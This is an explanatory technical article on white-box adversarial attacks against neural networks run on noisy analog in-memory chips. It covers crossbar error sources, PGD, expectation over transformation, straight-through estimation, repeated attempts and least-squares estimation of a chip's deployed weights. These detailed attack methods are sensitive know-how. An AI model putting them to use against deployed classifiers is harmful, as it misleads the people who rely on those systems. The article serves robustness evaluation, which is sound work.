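# White-box attacks on noisy analog AI chips: estimating the deployed weights

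## How an analog chip runs a neural network and what a gradient attack needs

Analog in-memory computing runs neural networks on chips that calculate inside their own memory. An ordinary processor stores a network's weights (the numbers set by training) in one place and does its arithmetic in another, so it spends much of its time and energy moving weights between the two. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of one or more tiny memory devices, and the current through those devices performs the multiplication. This method is less precise because a device rarely ends up with exactly the intended conductance, and its conductance also varies from one use to the next.

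Image classifiers and other neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that the network gets them wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to calculate which small alteration will most increase the network's error. Anyone with a copy of the network as it runs on a deterministic digital chip can do this calculation exactly. For an analog chip, the copy contains only the target weights, which the chip is meant to hold. The network actually runs on the deployed weights, which are the values the chip's conductances represent after all errors are included. An attacker who wants accurate gradients therefore has to estimate the deployed weights from the chip's behaviour.

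### Multiplication by Ohm's law

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a vector of inputs by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to every entry of the result (often the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and passes the output to the next layer. Most of the computation is matrix-vector multiplication (MVM). Analog hardware performs this part on a crossbar, also called a tile, which is a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing.

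Two laws of elementary physics explain the operation, as Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, set out. By Ohm's law, a device with conductance g under a voltage v passes a current gv, which is a product. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into one wire add up, which makes a sum of products. If the chip applies a vector of voltages v to one set of wires and measures the currents i on the other set, then

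$$i = Gv,$$

where G is the matrix of conductances. The crossbar forms all the products at once, whereas the number of operations in a digital processor grows with the square of the matrix size.

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have devices with conductances of 50 and 30 microsiemens (microamperes per volt) on the first output wire, and 10 and 40 on the second. If the chip applies 0.2 volts to the first input wire and 0.1 volts to the second, the first output wire carries 50 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 13 microamperes, and the second carries 10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 6 microamperes.

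Conductances cannot be negative, but weights can. Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2023), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, describe the usual remedy: at least two devices per weight, one for a positive component and one for a negative. The effective conductance is the difference G⁺ − G⁻, and a linear rule converts weights into conductances,

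$$G = W \times \frac{G_{max}}{W_{max}},$$

where W_max is the largest absolute weight in the layer and G_max the largest conductance that the hardware can reliably program. Suppose that the largest weight in the example is 0.5 and that G_max is 50 microsiemens, so that one unit of weight corresponds to 100 microsiemens. If the second weight in the first row is −0.3 rather than 0.3, its positive device stays near zero, its negative device receives 30 microsiemens, and the first output falls to 10 − 3 = 7 microamperes. Division by 100 turns the two currents back into the numbers that a digital computer would have found, 0.07 and 0.06.

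Real crossbars are larger. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes the IBM HERMES Project Chip, which has 64 cores. Each core has a crossbar for a 256 × 256 matrix, so the chip can hold 4,194,304 weights. Its devices contain a phase-change material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous, and heating pulses change the proportion of the two. Each weight uses four devices, two for each sign. The chip's input pulses all have the same voltage, and a larger input gets a longer pulse. In the example above, the first pulse would last twice as long as the second, and the result would be a quantity of charge instead of a steady current.

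Convolutional networks, the standard design for image classification, can run the same way. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) flattened each filter into a single column of the crossbar and fed in the image one patch at a time, which takes n² multiplications for an image of n × n pixels. A 32 × 32 image therefore requires 1,024 reads of the same conductances in one layer, so anything that fluctuates between reads can change many times before the network produces an output.

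### Where the errors enter

A crossbar needs digital-to-analog converters (DACs) to turn a layer's input numbers into pulses, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) to turn the resulting currents back into numbers. Both round because their resolution is finite, and they may also have offsets or respond unevenly across their range. On the HERMES chip, a one-time calibration, independent of the network, corrects most of these errors. The remaining rounding is repeatable because the same current gives the same number, so an attacker who knows the converter's step size can reproduce it in software.

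Mannocci and colleagues collect the imperfections in one expression for the current that a real crossbar delivers:

$$\tilde{i} = (G + \delta G)(v + \delta v) + \delta i.$$

Here δv stands for errors in the input voltages, δG for errors in the conductances and δi for errors that enter at the output. A conductance error is multiplied by the input, so it has no effect on a wire whose input is zero, while an output error is added in full regardless of the input.

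Programming noise is the part of δG that arises once, when the chip writes the weights. The HERMES chip writes in a closed loop. It reads a device, compares the reading with the intended conductance, applies a pulse in proportion to the difference and repeats this until the reading falls within a set margin. Some error remains after programming. If the device meant for 40 microsiemens in the example ends at 38, the second output is 5.8 microamperes instead of 6. This shortfall is the same at every multiplication with the same input until someone reprograms the device, so an observer can in principle measure the error.

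Read noise, by contrast, occurs at every read. The same device may measure 37.6 microsiemens on one read and 38.3 on the next. In phase-change memory, the two main components of read noise are 1/f noise and random telegraph noise. The 1/f noise is stronger at lower frequencies, so successive reads are not independent. In random telegraph noise, the conductance jumps back and forth between distinct levels. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) label read noise as independent of the input in one caption, but in the main text they treat the effect of all weight noise as dependent on the input, as the product (G + δG)v implies.

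Output noise also recurs at every read. It comes from the amplifiers and other circuits at the edge of the crossbar and belongs to the term δi. For convenience, Lammie and colleagues also use output noise in their computer model of the chip to represent small effects such as the voltage lost along the wires when large currents flow. But the inputs and conductances determine this voltage loss, and Mannocci and colleagues count it among the static errors, so a patient enough attacker could model it instead of treating it as random.

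The conductance of a phase-change device drifts from its programmed value over hours and days, whether or not the chip is in use. The total change grows with the logarithm of time, so most of it comes early. Designers can cancel part of this drift. *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing*, a review by Antolini, Zavalloni and colleagues (2025), describes a prototype that calculates with ratios between stored conductances, which are more stable than the conductances themselves. As the weights drift, an attacker's earlier estimate of them becomes less accurate.

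Joshi and colleagues put the combined conductance error of existing devices at 1 to 10 per cent of the target value.

### The gradient and its ingredients

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from an input x with correct label y, or from a random point close to x, and repeats the step

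$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and θ is the weights. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with a small change in each pixel. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, moving every pixel by the same amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any out-of-range pixel back into the permitted set S, which typically keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. With a single step of size ε, PGD reduces to the older fast gradient sign method.

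Mądry and colleagues argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) is about as strong as a gradient attack can be. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that other gradient methods would not find much better solutions. Their evidence comes from networks whose gradients the attacker can compute exactly, so it does not automatically apply to a chip whose gradients the attacker can only estimate.

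Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backward from the network's output to its input. The attacker first needs the output, because for the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the class scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector that has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. To carry this derivative back through a layer z = Wa, the attacker multiplies it by the transposed matrix Wᵀ, which requires knowing the weights. A rectifier passes the derivative only where its own input was positive, which the attacker can tell from the inputs to each layer on that run. Rounding in the converters has no useful derivative, so Lammie and colleagues pass the gradient through those steps unchanged, a common technique called a straight-through estimator.

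To illustrate the attack on the two-by-two layer, suppose its outputs, 0.07 and 0.06, are the scores of two classes and the first class is correct. The probabilities are both close to one half, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is about (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying by the transposed weights gives about −0.2 for the first input and 0.35 for the second, so PGD lowers the first input and raises the second. With a step of 0.01, which is also the limit ε in this example, the input becomes (0.19, 0.11), the scores become 0.062 and 0.063, and the network misclassifies the input.

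Other attacks don't use gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) recolours randomly placed squares of the image and keeps every change that reduces the true class's lead in the scores. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) introduced OnePixel, which evolves a population of 400 candidate changes to a single pixel using only the network's class probabilities.

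### Measuring success on unequal platforms

An analog chip usually classifies ordinary images a little less accurately than the same network does in software. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the original network of Lammie and colleagues reached 88.42 per cent accuracy in software and 84.31 per cent on the chip. The chip therefore misclassifies about four more images in every hundred even without an attack, and counting all errors under attack would attribute these to the attacker.

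The adversarial success rate (ASR) excludes images that the platform misclassifies even without an attack. It is the share of the remaining images that the platform misclassifies after the attacker alters them. Lammie and colleagues tested whether the ASR is independent of accuracy on unaltered images by attacking one network at successive stages of its training. Between the tenth and the hundredth pass through the training data, accuracy rose from 64 to 88 per cent, while the ASR of a fixed PGD attack stayed between 85 and 87 per cent and that of OnePixel between 64 and 66 per cent. The ASR was clearly different only for the barely trained network, which had an accuracy of 22 per cent.

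That test used a deterministic network, though. On noisy hardware, an image near the boundary between two classes may be classified correctly on one read and incorrectly on the next, even without an attack. Such an image passes the filter and then counts as a success for the attacker, so the ASR on an analog chip somewhat overstates the effect of the alteration.

Hardware-aware training, which means training a network with artificial noise so that it tolerates the chip's errors, is a second reason to be careful when comparing platforms. Joshi and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise to the weights in every forward pass and use the clean weights in the backward pass. The noise's standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the layer's largest weight. With a fraction of up to about 8 per cent, their network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed close to its software baseline of 93.87 per cent, and it was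 93.75 per cent after they programmed the weights into phase-change devices. In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of retraining to many larger networks, with a more realistic model of the crossbar.

A network trained to tolerate disturbed weights may also tolerate disturbed inputs better. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that such training significantly improved adversarial robustness, even when the designers had only limited knowledge of the hardware's imperfections. Some of the resistance observed on an analog chip may therefore come from the training and would also appear on a digital computer. A fair comparison requires running the same retrained network on both.

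### What the attacker knows

The least informed white-box attacker knows only the target weights. This attacker might have obtained the trained model from a public repository or a leak, and attacks it in software without accounting for the chip. In the small example, this attack fails because the device that ended at 38 microsiemens instead of 40 lowers the second score. For the altered input (0.19, 0.11), the chip computes scores of 0.062 and 0.061, so it still chooses the correct class. The attacker changed the input in the right direction, and another step would have succeeded, but it would have exceeded the limit of 0.01.

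A better informed attacker has a simulation of the hardware with the right converters and noise statistics. In the model of Lammie and colleagues, the spread of the programming errors depends on the size of the weight, the read noise for each conductance comes from a table of measurements, and the output noise has constant spread. An attacker can use such a simulation to test altered inputs on simulated chips like the target. The simulation cannot supply the target's own programming errors, because two chips that carry the same trained network differ in every device. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) compared attackers who knew nothing of the analog hardware with attackers who had a model of it, and called the latter "Hardware-in-Loop". Lammie and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for attacks on a physical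 chip as well, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone whether an attack used physical hardware.

The most powerful attacker has the chip and runs each forward pass on it, recording every layer's input and the final output. The attacker estimates the deployed weights from the crossbars' inputs and outputs, then computes the gradient digitally, using these surrogate weights in place of the target weights. When the conductances have drifted, the attacker can update the estimate by measuring again. Lammie and colleagues read the signals through the chip's own software, but an outsider would have to probe the circuits or infer the values from a side channel, such as the chip's power consumption. The resulting adversarial inputs are also specific to one chip, so they are poorly suited to attacking thousands of devices that run the same model.

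## Theory: how unknown weights and noisy reads weaken a gradient attack

How much an analog chip's errors cost an attacker depends on whether they stay the same from one read to the next. If W stands for a layer's target weights, the weights that act on the input at read t are

$$W_t = W + E + N(t).$$

E is the fixed part of the error, mostly programming noise, though drift changes it slowly. N(t) is the fluctuation around E, mostly read noise. The device in the earlier example ended at 38 microsiemens instead of 40, so its E is −2, and its reads of 37.6 and 38.3 give N(t) values of −0.4 and 0.3.

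The fixed error biases the attacker's gradient. An attacker who computes with W gets the same slightly wrong direction every time, and only measurements of the chip can correct it. The fluctuation N(t) makes the gradient noisy because two reads give different gradients, though an average over many reads comes closer to the right one. The fluctuation also makes the classification random, so even a perfectly computed adversarial input may fool the network on one read and fail on the next. Output noise has the same two effects, although it is not an error in the weights.

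### A single linear layer

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, explained the protective effect of crossbar errors with a short formula. If the errors reduce the output current I by γ, the best perturbation changes from ε sgn(∇I) to ε sgn(∇(I − γ)). The formula gives the new direction of the perturbation but not how much weaker the attack becomes.

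A single linear layer gives a rough answer. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result. Suppose that the attacker wants to raise one output of the layer and may change each of its n inputs by at most ε. The target weights wᵢ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and spread s, and the fixed errors Eᵢ follow an independent one with spread e. An attacker who knows the deployed weights moves every input along the sign of wᵢ + Eᵢ, which raises the output by

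$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i + E_i| \approx \varepsilon n \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}.$$

An attacker who knows only the target weights uses the sign of wᵢ. The errors are then as likely to help as to hurt, they cancel in the sum, and the output rises by about εn√(2/π) s. The share of the full effect that remains is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (e/s)^2}}.$$

When the errors are half as large as the weights, the attack keeps 89 per cent of its effect, although about 15 per cent of the signs are wrong. Wrong signs occur mostly where the weight is close to zero, and those inputs matter least. If wrong signs were equally likely at every weight size, the same number would reduce the effect by 30 per cent. Even when the errors are as large as the weights, the attack keeps 71 per cent of its effect.

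So random errors in one linear layer barely protect the network. An attacker who keeps 89 per cent of the attack's effect can make up the loss by raising the limit ε from 8/255 to 9/255. With a 10 per cent error, the upper end of the range that Joshi and colleagues gave for existing devices, the loss is half a per cent. Having many inputs also helps the attacker. The attacker's changes all push the output the same way, so their effect grows with the number of inputs, n, while the random errors partly cancel and their effect grows only with the square root of n.

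### Depth and flipped rectifiers

In a deep network, the backward pass multiplies by one transposed matrix per layer, so each layer's errors turn the gradient a little further from its true direction. Wrong weights also cause errors in the forward pass. Each layer passes its wrong outputs to the next, and some rectifiers are on in the attacker's copy of the network but off on the chip, or the reverse. At these rectifiers, the attacker's backward pass lets through a derivative that it should block, or blocks one that it should let through.

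The same kind of calculation estimates the size of the two problems for a network with ten wide layers of rectifiers with random weights, each with its own fixed errors, followed by an error-free final layer. Each layer multiplies the agreement between the computed and the true gradient by the one-layer factor. If the attacker runs the forward pass in software, each layer also multiplies the agreement by the share of its rectifiers that do not flip. With errors a tenth as large as the weights, 3 per cent of the rectifiers flip in the first layer and 9 per cent in the tenth.

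| Size of errors relative to weights (e/s) | One linear layer | Ten layers, layer inputs recorded on the chip | Ten layers, everything computed from target weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 95% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 33% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 71% | 3% | under 1% |

*Share of a sign attack's full effect that remains (original calculation).*

These percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because trained networks have structured weights and often shortcut connections between layers. They still show why an error that is harmless in one layer can matter across ten layers, and that most of the damage comes from flipped rectifiers when the errors are small.

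An attacker with access to the chip can correct that part of the bias, because the layer inputs recorded during a forward pass on the chip show which rectifiers were active on that read. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, the best-informed attacker recorded all activations on the emulated crossbar but computed the derivatives as if the crossbar were exact. The remaining bias comes from the weights used in the backward pass, and the attacker can reduce it by fitting surrogate weights with least squares.

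### A physical forward pass with a digital backward pass

Experiments on training physical systems support this division of labour. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, built neural networks out of a vibrating metal plate, an electronic circuit and laser pulses in a crystal. Nobody can run backpropagation through a metal plate, so they used a method called physics-aware training. The physical system f_p computes the output of every layer, and a differentiable digital model f_m of the same system supplies the derivatives:

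$$g^{[l-1]} = \left[\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial x}\big(x^{[l]}, \theta^{[l]}\big)\right]^{T} g^{[l]}.$$

Here g is the derivative of the loss passed backward through the network, θ is the layer's adjustable settings, and x^[l] is the input the physical layer actually received. The error at the network's output is exact because it is measured, so only the derivatives used to carry it back through the layers are approximate.

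Their network of laser pulses had five layers and classified spoken vowels. The digital model of each layer typically had an error of only 1 to 2 per cent in each element of the output. But when they trained the network entirely in the model, which included noise, and transferred the settings to the experiment, accuracy reached only about 40 per cent. It reached 93 per cent when they used the physical system for the forward pass and the same model for the backward pass. Wright, Onodera and colleagues attributed the failure of purely digital training to mismatches that compound through the layers in the preprint of this work, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021). The electronic circuit was harder to model, with errors of 5 to 10 per cent, but the network that used it still learned to recognise handwritten digits with 93 per cent accuracy.

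Perfect knowledge of the forward computation may be desirable, but these experiments succeeded with much less. Their results contradict *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023), which says that backpropagation requires perfect knowledge and gives this as a reason to avoid it in physical systems. The paper offers a training method that needs no model of the layers.

A white-box attack uses the same chain of derivatives and carries it back to the network's input, but the evidence from training only partly transfers. According to Wright and colleagues, training can in principle succeed if the estimated gradient points closer to the true gradient than to its opposite, because training can continue for as long as it needs to. An attacker has to stop at the limit ε. In the linear layer above, every input ends at its limit in the direction of the attacker's sign, no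 matter how many steps the attack takes, so an attacker who starts with 71 per cent of the full effect also finishes with 71 per cent. This attacker can still measure the true loss with a forward pass and keep the best of several candidates.

### Obfuscated gradients and straight-through estimation

Security researchers have already seen unusable gradients in software defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients: adversarial examples still existed, but the defence kept gradient attacks from finding them. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

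They distinguished three causes. Gradients are shattered when an operation has no useful derivative, stochastic when the network or its input changes at random, and vanishing or exploding when the computation is extremely deep. An analog chip has shattered gradients because its converters round values, and stochastic gradients because of N(t). The fixed error E fits none of the three. The attackers in that study knew the weights and the distribution of any randomness, and lacked only the random values drawn at test time. E is also drawn at random, but it then stays fixed, so an attacker can measure it and reuse the result.

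Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100 per cent success.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

Other researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs do not cover every case. It focuses on defences that inject noise into the network, and finds that their apparent robustness often comes mainly from obfuscation. An analog chip also injects noise, though not as an intended defence, so its apparent robustness may have the same source.

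Against shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operation forward and a smooth substitute backward. The straight-through estimator is the special case for an operation g whose output is close to its input, such as rounding. Its derivative is then roughly 1, and

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

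The attacker therefore evaluates the gradient at the rounded value. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turned every pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Its inventors' attack left the network with 50 per cent accuracy at a limit of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to zero. The real operation had to stay in the forward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective or failed altogether. This agrees with what Wright and colleagues later found in training.

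Approximating a defence badly in the backward pass can weaken a gradient attack more than ignoring the defence there. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested a defence that applies a random series of image transformations before classification. They made every transformation differentiable so that they could compare substitutes with the exact gradient. Attacks using the exact gradient reduced accuracy from 87 to 26 per cent. Ignoring the transformations in the backward pass reduced it to 41 per cent, and using small neural networks trained to imitate them reduced it only to 65 per cent. One reason they suggest is that a single bad approximation in a chain can ruin the whole gradient.

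Conditions are better for a crossbar because rounding in a converter with fine steps changes a value very little, and the crossbar itself computes something close to a matrix product, whose derivative is simple. An attacker who fits an elaborate model to the chip's remaining imperfections should still check that it works better than the plain matrix.

### Averaging over reads

Athalye and colleagues dealt with stochastic gradients through expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker aims to raise the loss averaged over the randomness instead of the loss on any single draw. Because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, the attacker can estimate it from k draws before every step:

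$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L(x)] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L_i(x).$$

The mean of k independent draws, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k. By the one-layer formula, when the noise in each element of the gradient is as large as the element's typical value, the attack keeps 71 per cent of its effect with one draw, 89 per cent with four and 95 per cent with ten.

On a real chip, a draw is one forward pass. The backward pass uses the same surrogate weights in every draw, so the fresh noise enters through the recorded layer inputs and the output. Averaging over draws removes this noise but not the error in the surrogate weights, because that error is the same each time.

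Stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen outputs of every layer to zero, is the most like a noisy crossbar of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Its inventors had tested it only with a single step along one random gradient. Using ten random draws per step, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 per cent at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. They also broke a defence that resizes and pads the image at random. Its inventors had attacked it with a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8 per cent accuracy, and considered a broader attack computationally impossible. EOT reduced its accuracy to zero.

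The number of draws an attacker needs varies. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack on a defence that randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image. The attack combined the straight-through estimator with an average over 40 random masks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), five draws made an attack substantially stronger than one, and ten added little. But *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence, reports that going from 10 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 1.1 points at 1/255. A test with few draws can therefore overstate a noisy network's robustness, especially at large limits.

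More draws are only one way to reduce the variance. Sitawarin and colleagues refer to a known bound for stochastic gradient descent: after T steps, the remaining error is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The bound is only a guide, because it holds for smooth convex functions and a neural network's loss is not convex. It suggests that noise slows an attack without stopping it. They therefore looked for attacks whose gradients vary less. They averaged the class scores before computing the loss, replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the best wrong score and the correct one, gave more weight to the gradient through the network's shortcut connections, and added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, this attack reduced a random-transformation defence to 6 per cent accuracy, compared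 with 70 per cent under standard EOT. On CIFAR-10, the difference was small, with 30 per cent accuracy compared with 34.

The attack needed more than a thousand steps before the accuracy levelled off, which at ten draws per step means over ten thousand forward passes. Lammie and colleagues point out that the steps usually have to run one after another on an analog chip, because each new input depends on the gradient of the previous one. Slow noise and drift can therefore change the conductances during a long attack.

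Slow noise also limits averaging. If half the variance comes from fluctuations that barely change while the attacker collects the draws, averaging ten draws reduces the variance to 55 per cent of its single-draw value, compared with 10 per cent for ten independent draws. This matters only if the attacker uses the adversarial input later, after the slow noise has changed. In an immediate attack, the slow noise is still present, so the gradient should include it.

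An attacker who has only a simulation can also apply EOT to the fixed error by drawing a new E each time, as if from a new chip. This produces an input that works on the average chip. It will usually be weaker against a particular chip than an input based on accurate measurements of that chip, but it can be used against many chips that hold the same trained network.

### The random verdict

Suppose now that the attacker has found the best possible input. The chip's answer still depends on the read. Let m be the lead of the wrong class over the correct one, averaged over reads, and let σ now stand for the spread of that lead from one read to the next. If the noise is Gaussian, the input succeeds on a given read with probability

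$$p = \Phi(m/\sigma),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input exactly on the boundary succeeds half the time. A lead of one σ gives 84 per cent and a lead of two gives 98, while an input that falls short by 0.84σ succeeds on 20 per cent of reads.

Attacks designed for deterministic networks often stop as soon as the network makes a mistake. On noisy hardware, this may leave the input near the boundary, or even on the side where the network usually classifies it correctly. Sitawarin and colleagues found that their Imagenette defence kept 85 per cent accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, combined with EOT. Its accuracy was 89 per cent without any attack and 70 per cent under ordinary EOT. They attribute AutoAttack's weaker result partly to its stopping once it has produced a misclassification. Against a chip, the attacker should continue past the boundary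 as far as the limit ε allows.

The definition of success matters just as much. Athalye and colleagues counted an input as a success only if the network misclassified it ten times out of ten. An input that succeeds on 80 per cent of reads has an 11 per cent chance of passing this test, yet it is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten reads. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for judging a randomised classifier by its averaged output, and found that its own defence needed about 150 draws for a stable verdict. This is reasonable for a defence that does average its outputs, but an analog chip normally answers after a single forward pass, so the success rate per read describes it better. The average gives the sign of m but not how often the attack works in use.

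### Trying again

If a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, they can submit the same input again. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made this argument against randomised defences in general in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They call the effect the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a random classifier gets an input right with probability p, it gets it right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which shrinks with every attempt unless p is 1. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer each time, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker. They tested this with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image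 and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew when the noise was fresh each time, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed constant when the same noise was reused.

Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that randomness contributes little to robustness. Their evidence for this is less uniform. For randomised smoothing with at least five copies, and for a second defence, fixed noise protected against PGD about as well as fresh noise. For a third defence, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with fresh noise and 67 per cent with fixed noise, but alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83 per cent. Fresh noise therefore hindered the gradient attack in that case, although most of the protection did not depend on it. They also accept that randomness helps against attacks that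 only query the model.

An analog chip falls between their two cases. Its fixed error E acts like the noise that never changes. Suppose an input has a 20 per cent chance of success on a chip that the attacker has not measured. If all the uncertainty comes from E, the input works on that chip either every time or never, so ten attempts still give a 20 per cent chance of at least one success. If half the variance comes from E and half from fresh noise, ten attempts give about 62 per cent (again an original calculation). An attacker who can try the input on ten different chips with the same trained network again has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, because every chip has its own E.

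Slow noise has a similar effect for a limited time. The 1/f fluctuation is almost the same for attempts in quick succession, and a device with random telegraph noise may stay at one level throughout. Repeated attempts therefore raise the chance of success less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. An attacker who has failed several times does better to wait before trying again, but after a success, an immediate repetition is more likely to succeed than a later one.

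## Theory: estimating the deployed weights from inputs and outputs

To remove the bias caused by the fixed error E, the attacker has to find the deployed weights, W + E. Each read of the crossbar multiplies an input by these weights, so if the attacker records the input and output, only the weights are unknown. With enough reads, the attacker can estimate them by regression.

### Lengths or squared lengths

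Lammie and colleagues state the problem for B reads as

$$\hat{G} = \underset{\hat{G}}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \|\hat{G}x_b - \tilde{y}_b\|_2.$$

Here x_b is the input vector of read b and ỹ_b is the noisy output the attacker measured. The double bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attacker looks for the matrix Ĝ whose predicted outputs are closest to the measured ones. The entries of Ĝ are the surrogate weights.

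This formula adds up lengths, while ordinary least squares adds up squared lengths. The two are easy to confuse because minimising an unsquared norm can also be ordinary least squares. For example, *One-step regression and classification with crosspoint resistive memory arrays* (2020) minimises the length of a single error vector covering all the data points, which has the same solution as minimising its square. But squaring each length in a sum usually moves the minimum, because it changes how much each read counts.

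In the squared version, a read with ten times the usual error contributes a hundred times as much to the sum as a normal read, compared with ten times in the printed version. The printed version is therefore less affected by an occasional very bad read, such as one taken during a disturbance of the supply voltage. However, it has no closed-form solution, so the attacker has to solve it iteratively.

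For a tile with 256 outputs and ordinary Gaussian noise, the choice hardly matters. The combined length of 256 independent errors varies by only about 4 per cent from read to read, so both versions treat the reads almost equally. For the same reason, the printed version offers little protection against a jump in a single device. If one output is off by ten times its usual error, the length grows by 18 per cent, and the read still counts 85 per cent as much as the others. These and the other calculations in this section are original illustrations unless a source is named.

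The squared version has a simple solution. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the B inputs, and Y the matrix whose columns are the B measured outputs. The sum of squares is smallest where its derivative is zero, which requires (ĜX − Y)Xᵀ = 0, so

$$\hat{G} = YX^T(XX^T)^{-1}.$$

This formula does not use the target weights, so it also works for an attacker who has the chip but has never seen the trained model. Engineers use the same method for ordinary purposes. AIHWKIT, IBM's simulation toolkit for analog hardware, has used least squares to read weights since version 0.7.1, released in March 2023, according to its *Changelog*.

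### When the weights are identifiable

The inverse in the formula exists only if the inputs span the input space. *Learning in memristive electrical circuits* (2024) gives the equivalent condition, that the data matrix must have full column rank, for a crossbar that solves least-squares problems.

The two-by-two layer from the earlier example shows why. Its second output has target weights of 0.1 and 0.4, but the second device ended at 38 microsiemens, so the deployed weights are 0.1 and 0.38. Without read noise, the input (0.2, 0.1) gives an output of 0.058. Many pairs of weights would give this output, including 0.09 and 0.4 as well as the deployed 0.1 and 0.38. The input (0.1, 0.2) gives 0.086, and only 0.1 and 0.38 fit both results. If the attacker had chosen (0.4, 0.2) as the second input, the output would have been 0.116, twice the first result, and the weights would still be ambiguous.

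A tile with 256 inputs needs at least 256 reads for the same reason. With fewer, the attacker can take any solution and add a matrix that gives zero for every recorded input without changing the fit. The pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix, still returns an answer. It picks the solution with the smallest entries, which sets the weights to zero along every direction that the inputs missed. This choice is arbitrary and usually poor for an attacker who knows the target weights.

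Missing directions don't always matter to the attack. If a rectifier in the previous layer stays off for every recorded image, the corresponding input to this layer is always zero, so its weights remain unknown. The rectifier's derivative is also zero in the backward pass, so the attacker doesn't need those weights until an altered image switches the rectifier on.

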